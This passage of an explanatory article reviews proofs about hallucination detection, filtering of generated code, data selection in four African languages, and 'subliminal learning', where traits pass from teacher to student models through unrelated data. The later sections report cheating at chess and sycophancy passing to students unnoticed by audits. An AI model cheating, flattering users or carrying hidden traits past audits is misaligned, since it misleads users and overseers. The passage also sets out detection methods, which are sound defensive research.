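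Many collections fail this condition. *Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations* (2026) points out that identification is impossible even for the regular languages, the sets of strings that a finite-state machine can recognise. But small changes to the list can make it possible. If the endless world is removed, a program can guess that the largest order shown so far is the last one, and it will eventually be right. Identification is also possible in an example that Karbasi and colleagues present as impossible. World *i* in their example contains all multiples of *i*, so the smallest number shown eventually gives the answer.

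Generating true statements is easier than detecting false ones. Karbasi and colleagues cite Kleinberg and Mullainathan's result that a program can learn to produce new true statements from correct examples alone, for any countable list of infinite languages (a list is countable if its items can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on). A generator can stay within a safe part of the language, whereas a detector has to judge whatever a generator might produce.

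### What labelled errors add

Karbasi and colleagues prove that detection becomes possible for every countable list of worlds if the detector also sees false statements labelled as false. Their detector reports hallucination as soon as it sees a statement labelled false that the generator can produce. In world 500, the detector can decide as soon as it sees the label "order 501 does not exist".

Karbasi and colleagues take this as theoretical support for training models with human feedback, but the support is limited because their game eventually shows the detector every possible statement with its label. The detector can wait for these labels and never has to recognise a new error from its likeness to old ones, as a practical detector must. The theorem also sets no limit on how long the detector may have to wait. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labelled errors a detector needs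 and what happens when some labels are wrong.

Li and colleagues show that a single wrong example can make identification impossible. Suppose exactly one order number is missing, and a program must identify it from examples of orders that supposedly exist. If one example may be wrong, an adversary who chooses the examples can show every number, including the missing one, and the program cannot tell which it is.

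The paper also studies a weaker kind of label, in which the program sees pairs of statements and knows that one is true and one is false, but not which. Pairs work better in this example because every correct pair contains the missing order, which therefore stands out even if any finite number of pairs are wrong. When the data contains no mistakes, however, pairs allow identification for fewer lists of worlds than correct examples do.

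### The "is it valid?" bound

In full, the bound with which Kalai and colleagues tie a generator's error rate to its misclassification rate is

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*.

Here err is the share of the generator's outputs that are errors, and |*V*| and |*E*| are the numbers of plausible valid outputs and plausible erroneous outputs. The term err_iiv is the misclassification rate on an "is it valid?" test, in which half the items are valid examples from the training distribution and half are errors picked at random. The generator itself is the classifier, and it accepts any output to which it assigns a probability above 1/|*E*|. The term *δ* measures miscalibration as the difference between the share of the generator's outputs that the classifier accepts and the share of training examples that it accepts.

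In the proof, twice the misclassification rate equals *r* + *a*, where *r* is the share of valid examples that the classifier rejects and *a* is the share of errors that it accepts.

- Each accepted error has a probability above 1/|*E*|, so the generator produces accepted errors at least a share *a* of the time.
- The generator produces rejected outputs at least a share *r* − *δ* of the time. Valid outputs make up at most |*V*|/|*E*| of this, because each has a probability of at most 1/|*E*|. The rest are errors.

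Adding the two gives the bound.

Suppose a model has no information about a person's birthday but has to name a date. One date is valid and 364 are errors. The model gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects them all. It classifies every error correctly but misclassifies the valid date, so its misclassification rate is 50%. With *δ* = 0, the model's error rate must be at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. Its actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

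This bound limits generators rather than detectors in general, because its classifier uses only the generator's own probabilities. Someone with a register of births could classify all 365 dates correctly, however often the model was wrong.

The bound also assumes error-free training data, though Kalai and colleagues expect errors in real data to make models err more. It implies errors only if *δ* is small, which is typical after the first round of training but not necessarily after later rounds. They write that hallucinations are "inevitable only for base models", meaning models that have had only the first round. A system that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know" can avoid hallucinating entirely.

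Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, prove that a model able to produce any statement outside its training data can almost certainly produce a false one, and that giving up calibration doesn't prevent this. If at most *K* statements are true and |*U*| statements are missing from the training data, that probability is at least 1 − *K*/|*U*|. With 1,000 true statements and a million missing ones, it is at least 99.9%. The proof uses the framework of Kalai and Vempala's earlier paper *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, which deals with facts that the training data can't settle.

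According to the proof, a model can avoid hallucinating only by repeating its training data, which would defeat the purpose of most synthetic data. But the proof assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, so there is no pattern to learn. This assumption is reasonable for birthdays but wrong for arithmetic. Das and Srivastava also suggest that feedback on a model's outputs could reduce hallucination even if the model keeps producing new statements.

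### How errors can be both inevitable and rare

The broadest claim of inevitability comes from Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*. Their proof lists all models in a numbered series and all questions in another, then defines the truth so that the first model is wrong on the first question, the second model on the second question, and so on:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
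|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | yes |
| Model 2 | no | **no** | yes |
| Model 3 | yes | yes | **no** |
| Truth | no | yes | yes |

The truth is defined as the opposite of each answer in bold, so every model is wrong at least once. When questions can have more than two answers, a similar construction makes every model wrong on infinitely many questions. But this "truth" was chosen only to contradict the models, and the proof gives no reason to think that anyone would ask the questions they get wrong.

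Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the result and prove that the probability of a wrong answer can still be made as small as one likes. The two results are compatible because an infinite set of questions can have a tiny total probability. Suppose users ask question 1 half of the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A system that answers only the first 20 questions correctly is wrong on infinitely many questions, but users get a wrong answer only about one time in a million.

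The system in their proof memorises its training examples. Given enough correct examples, drawn from the same distribution as users' questions, it has almost certainly seen the next question before. If nearly all questions have at most 20 characters from an alphabet of 27, the proof's formula sets "enough" at more than 10³⁰ examples. Suzuki and colleagues don't offer this as a practical method. They argue that when hallucinations are a practical problem, the cause is the data or the algorithm, not the kind of limit that Xu and colleagues prove.

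Errors can also go on forever while becoming rarer. A generator that is wrong on its 1st, 2nd, 4th, 8th and 16th outputs, and so on, never stops making errors, but makes only 20 in its first million outputs. Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, prove that for some collections of languages no generator is guaranteed ever to stop making errors, yet there is one whose error rate falls to zero as it produces more output. For other collections, the lowest achievable rate is 10%, 50% or any other chosen value. For one collection, an adversary can keep any given generator from ever producing a correct string. Proving that errors are inevitable therefore does not show how common they are.

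Tolerating rare errors can also make the output more varied. According to *Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations*, when the examples show almost none of a language, a generator whose error rate approaches zero can still cover nearly all of it, while one that must eventually stop making errors may cover almost none.

### Restricted domains and real error rates

Karbasi and colleagues' detector must decide whether a generator can ever produce a false statement, so one false statement among infinitely many counts as hallucination. A team with 1,000 tickets can ask an easier question, such as whether more than 1% of them are bad, and answer it with statistical confidence by labelling a random sample. Karbasi and colleagues list a similar question, whether the density of hallucinations exceeds a threshold, as an open problem in their setting.

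The impossibility result also requires an infinite list of possible worlds. If the shop can have at most 10,000 orders, the list is finite, and correct examples are enough for a detector to be right eventually. With the order database, it can be right immediately. These theorems don't rule out a perfect check of order numbers, product names or sums.

The theorems also do not predict how often current systems make or miss errors. Applying Kalai and colleagues' bound to a particular model requires measuring that model's misclassification rate and miscalibration. The proofs by Xu and colleagues and by Karbasi and colleagues contain no error rates. Some model judges had low recall in experiments, but that result is specific to those judges, their prompts and the evidence they received, and a better judge could have higher recall.

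## Do the faults that remain matter, and does stricter filtering help?

Some faults will get past any practical set of checks, and how much harm they do depends on what the data is for.

In a software test, one wrong record makes that test's result wrong, however good the other tests are. A benchmark averages its results, so one wrong answer in the key to 1,000 questions changes a score by at most 0.1 percentage points. Small errors still add up if they bias the score in the same direction, as in the language tests that became easier after models had filtered them.

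A model in training mostly learns patterns that many records share, so the effect of a wrong record depends on how many others contain the same mistake.

### Random and systematic errors

Suppose the shop generates 1,000 tickets to train a model that decides refunds, with 50 for each day from day 21 to day 40 after purchase. In one version, the generator gets 50 decisions wrong at random. In another, it applies "within 30 days" as "fewer than 30 days", so it rejects all 50 requests on day 30 and gets everything else right.

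| | Random errors | Systematic error |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions in the dataset | 50 of 1,000 | 50 of 1,000 |
| Wrong decisions among the 50 tickets for day 30 | 2 or 3 on average | 50 |
| What a model learns if it adopts the most common decision for each day | Accept on day 30 | Reject on day 30 |

Both datasets are 95% correct, and a person who reads 20 random tickets from either has a 64% chance of seeing an error. But only the systematic error teaches the model a wrong rule. Generating twice as many tickets doesn't help, because the model then trains on 100 wrong decisions for day 30 instead of 50.

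Random errors do more harm in small datasets. If there were only one ticket per day, an incorrect ticket would be the model's only evidence about that day. Many errors can also be harmless if they have little to do with the task, as with El Emam's synthetic patients.

### Strict and soft filters for code

In *Verification Limits Code LLM Training*, Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues (2025) tested whether a stricter filter, which should leave fewer errors, produces a better model. DeepSeek-V3 generated programming problems, solutions and tests. A filter then kept the solutions that passed a given share of their tests. For each version of the filter, the team trained the small model Command 7B on 70,000 of the kept solutions and 70,000 examples of contest code. The score is the share of benchmark problems that the trained model solved on the first attempt, averaged over three training runs.

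| Change to the training data | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Tests that target special cases, instead of minimal tests | +3 points |
| Tests designed to make at least one candidate solution fail | A further +1 point |
| Two tests to pass instead of one | +3 points |
| Three or four tests to pass instead of two | Lower |
| 40% hard and 20% easy problems, instead of the reverse | +6 points |

Better tests helped, but adding tests of the same quality helped only up to a total of two. With more than two, the filter removed hard problems more often than easy ones, according to another model's difficulty ratings.

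Loosening the filter recovered some of the loss. In most programming languages, accepting solutions that passed 60% to 80% of their tests gave better models than requiring 100%. This worked only with good tests. On one difficult benchmark, lowering the requirement to 70% raised the score by a point when the tests targeted special cases, but lowered it by half a point when the tests were minimal, because weak tests let too many bad solutions through. Two model judges, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, selected training data about as good as the better tests did, although only a third of the judges' selections overlapped with the tests' selections.

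### Why a strict filter discards good solutions

A correct program fails a test whose expected output is wrong. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10% of generated tests are wrong for easy problems and 30% for hard ones, and that the errors are independent. The table shows how many correct solutions pass the filter.

| Requirement | Correct solutions kept, easy problems | Correct solutions kept, hard problems |
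|---|---|---|
| Pass the only test | 90% | 70% |
| Pass both of two tests | 81% | 49% |
| Pass all four tests | 66% | 24% |
| Pass at least three of four tests | 95% | 65% |

Each added test filters out hard problems more than easy ones. Allowing one failed test restores most of what is lost, but it also lets in faulty solutions that only one test catches, so the other three tests have to be good at catching faults.

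Human programmers confirmed that the generated tests were unreliable. They reviewed 300 Python problems with minimal tests and found that only 21% of the test sets were both correct and complete, while another 54% were correct but left gaps. Of the solutions that failed the generated tests, 49% passed tests written by junior experts. Some of these solutions may still contain bugs that those tests missed, but the strict filter was clearly discarding many usable programs.

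Correctness still matters. Gureja and colleagues also trained models on two sets of solutions to the same problems, one that passed 85% of its tests on average and one that passed only 5%. The better set raised the score by 3 points. In *Learning What to Fail On*, requiring several judges to agree raised accuracy by about a point.

When the problems stay the same, training on solutions with fewer errors produces a better model. But a strict filter also removes hard problems, and in this experiment that loss could outweigh the gain in correctness. The faults that remained seem to have done little harm overall, since models trained on generated solutions scored within one point of models trained on human solutions to the same problems. These results all come from one small model trained to program, and the balance could differ for other models or tasks. Gureja and colleagues also cite an earlier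 comparison by Guha and colleagues in which filtering with generated tests brought no improvement.

### Cleaner data in four African languages

Outside programming, a team usually has to rely on a model judge, and the examples a judge rates highest may not be the most useful for training. *When Audit Quality Fails to Predict Downstream Utility* (Ha Xuan, Tran-Truong and Le, 2026) compared five ways of selecting synthetic examples in Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Yoruba. The two tasks were classifying news texts by topic and messages by sentiment. For each of the eight combinations of task and language, every method selected 64 examples from the same pool, and a small classifier was trained on these plus 64 real ones.

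The classifier's score is macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each class and averages the classes. It runs from 0 to 1.

| Selection method | Labels that the judge accepted | Classifier's score |
|---|---|---|
| Take the first 64 examples | 76.7% | 0.167 |
| Take those with the highest judged quality | 89.0% | 0.202 |
| Combine quality, complexity and diversity | 86.9% | 0.128 |
| Apply strict rules, then pick at random | 83.6% | 0.133 |
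| Apply strict rules, then rank | 90.4% | 0.163 |

The method with the most accepted labels did no better than taking the first 64 examples. Within each combination, the team also ranked the five methods by accepted labels and by the classifier's score. The correlation between the two rankings averaged 0.04, so the judge's verdict barely predicted which data would train the best classifier.

The evidence is weaker than that number suggests. Each correlation compares only five methods, and even if labels and scores were unrelated, the average of eight correlations could easily be 0.3 above or below zero. The team trained each classifier only once. Scores around 0.2 are very low, and nearly every method gave the same score in three of the eight combinations. Across the other five, the correlation between the methods' average label quality and average score was 0.50. However, the method with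 the most accepted labels scored lower than the one that ranked by judged quality (0.163 against 0.226).

The experiment also relied on a Qwen2.5 model to judge whether the labels were correct on text from a smaller Qwen2.5 model. No speaker of the languages checked the examples. The judge may have been wrong about which labels were correct. If so, the result reflects the judge's errors rather than a weak link between correctness and usefulness.

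One result resembles the loss of hard programming problems. The strict rules included a consistency check that only 33% of the Amharic candidates passed, compared with 53% to 59% in the other languages. On Amharic news, the method with the most accepted labels scored 0.105, while taking the first 64 examples scored 0.286. A check that works less well in one language can remove much of what a classifier needs to learn in that language.

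### When nothing in the data is wrong

A dataset can also change a model in a way that no record reveals. Cloud, Le and colleagues described this in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). Their basic experiment goes as follows:

1. Instruct a language model, the teacher, that it loves owls and thinks about them all the time.
2. Have the teacher continue lists of random numbers.
3. Discard every answer that contains anything other than numbers in the right format.
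4. Train a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on the remaining answers, without the instruction about owls.
5. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that the students chose owls 48 percentage points more often than the baseline. Teachers also passed on broadly harmful behaviour through numbers, even after a filter removed numbers with bad associations.

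Gisler and colleagues repeated the experiment with ordinary sentences. They instructed GPT-4.1 nano to love a particular animal and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences on other subjects, such as how microscopes work. A model judge discarded paraphrases that changed the meaning, and a keyword filter removed words connected with the animal. A second judge rejected only about 2% of what was left. Student models then trained on 10,000 of these paraphrases.

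The dolphin teacher's students chose dolphins 19.1 points more often than students of a teacher that had no such instruction. The effect was 11.1 points for eagles, but only 2 to 4 points for elephants, wolves and owls, and the result for owls could be chance. The preference for dolphins still rose by 18.1 points when the dolphin teacher paraphrased insults such as "Dolphins are vicious bullies who terrorize other sea-creatures". The error margins for these figures reflect differences between questions, not between repeated training runs, so they probably understate the uncertainty.

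Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. The instruction to love owls shifts the teacher's internal activations in a particular direction, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. A student that learns to write the same numbers acquires a similar shift, and if the student is a copy of the same model, that shift also makes it favor owls. The same numbers have other associations in a different model, which would explain why the preference usually doesn't transfer. The shift accounts for much, but not all, of the effect in their experiments.

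Skills and cheating can pass from teacher to student this way, as well as preferences. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to count letters and then had it answer unrelated instructions. A student trained on the text of those answers alone improved from 27.3% to 59.8% on letter counting. Another student, trained only on numbers from a teacher that cheated at chess, tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. The chess student learned from the teacher's probabilities for each token, which an ordinary dataset doesn't contain.

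### Is it an artifact of one training method?

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect depends on how the student is trained. LoRA, a common way to adapt a model that uses few computing resources, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them, whose size is called its rank. Full fine-tuning changes all the weights.

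In their experiments with number sequences, the effect was usually strongest at a middle rank. A preference for cats transferred most strongly at rank 8, and preferences for eagles, owls and wolves did so at rank 64. A preference for dolphins did not transfer at any rank. The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning.

The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. A Qwen student of a teacher model that favored wolves named them in 50.4% of its answers when tested with its training system prompt, but in only 12.9% when the system prompt was empty. The original model's rate was 8.9%.

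Nief and colleagues accept that subliminal learning happens, and even found it for several animals where Cloud and colleagues had found nothing in the same open model. But they dispute that it is a stable way for traits to spread. They couldn't examine the strong results from OpenAI's models, because OpenAI doesn't publish how its fine-tuning service works. The dolphin paraphrases also came through that service.

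Other work from 2026 partly supports this and partly contradicts it. Blank and colleagues found no effect with full fine-tuning in any of three models. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) also found none with AdamW, a widely used training algorithm, at any of eight learning rates. But full fine-tuning with plain gradient descent, a simpler algorithm, did pass on the preference, though less strongly than with LoRA. The same paper cites work by Feng in which full fine-tuning needed far more than 10,000 examples to show the effect.

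The clearest counterexample is in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026). Its teacher models each wrote 100,000 number sequences, ten times as many as in the experiments by Nief and colleagues. The student models then interpreted prompts for an image generator. With the prompt "My favorite animal.", fully fine-tuned students of a cat-loving teacher raised the share of cat pictures by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 9.9 for LoRA students. The result covers only one trait, one prompt and two fully fine-tuned students, but it is enough to refute the claim that full fine-tuning always prevents the effect.

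Some of the apparent dependence on rank may come from the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the weights. If the learning rate is poorly chosen, a student can look immune when it was only badly trained. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the best learning rate differs between ranks, so it tunes the learning rate separately for each rank and for full fine-tuning.

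"Artifact" is therefore too strong a word, but the evidence that the effect is fragile holds up. It varies with the animal, the model, the prompt, the amount of data and the training settings, and nobody can yet predict whether a particular pipeline will show it. Even if it occurred only with LoRA, it would still matter to the many teams that use LoRA.

### What the data's origin and the trained model can reveal

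A validator that reads records one at a time can't detect a preference for owls in lists of numbers, because each list is valid and the signal lies in small differences across thousands of them. Those differences affect only a closely related model. Removing suspicious words isn't enough either. In *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, Madl (2026) found that related tokens can carry a preference after its name has been removed. Madl also found that a tendency to agree with the user passed from teacher to student at about 63% of its original strength, and four different audits missed it.

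Knowing where the data came from helps more than stricter filtering. If the shop records which model, version and prompt produced each ticket, it can test that generator directly for unwanted behaviour, as Gisler and colleagues suggest. It can also remove every ticket from a generator it finds to be faulty. Using a generator from a different model family than the student should lower the risk, though Gisler and colleagues describe the evidence on transfer between families as mixed.

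Researchers can also test the trained model, preferably against a control. Dubiński and colleagues trained a second student on the same prompts, but with answers from the original model instead of the letter-counting teacher. This second student scored 26.6%, no better than before training, so the first student's improvement must have come from the teacher.

Such a test can miss a trait if it uses the wrong question or system prompt. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), a teacher that preferred emerald raised its student's preference for green more than for emerald. Testing the wolf student with an empty system prompt would have shown almost no sign of its trait, so the test should use the system prompts from training and those that real users will get.

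Two recent methods look for traits that nobody has thought to test for, but both need access to the model's weights. In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) train copies of one model on several datasets from the same teacher and compare how the weights change. What the model learns about each task varies between datasets, like random error, while the teacher's trait pushes the weights the same way every time, like systematic error. The method recovered animal preferences without anyone specifying what to look for. However, it returns a direction of change even when there is no trait, so a person has to amplify that direction in the model and check how the model behaves.

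Amjith and colleagues instead measure how strongly a student's weight changes line up with each of 12,688 English words. The teacher's favourite animal or colour ranked first for 24 of 30 students and in the top ten for the other six. When the teacher hated an animal or colour, the method ranked words such as "coward" and "stressful" highest and never put that animal or colour in the top ten.

Ordinary systematic errors are much easier to find in a trained model, if someone knows the right answers. The shop can test its refund model on one request for each day from 21 to 40 and compare the decisions with the 30-day rule. Those 20 requests would expose the mistake about day 30, while someone reading 20 random tickets would have a 36% chance of missing it.
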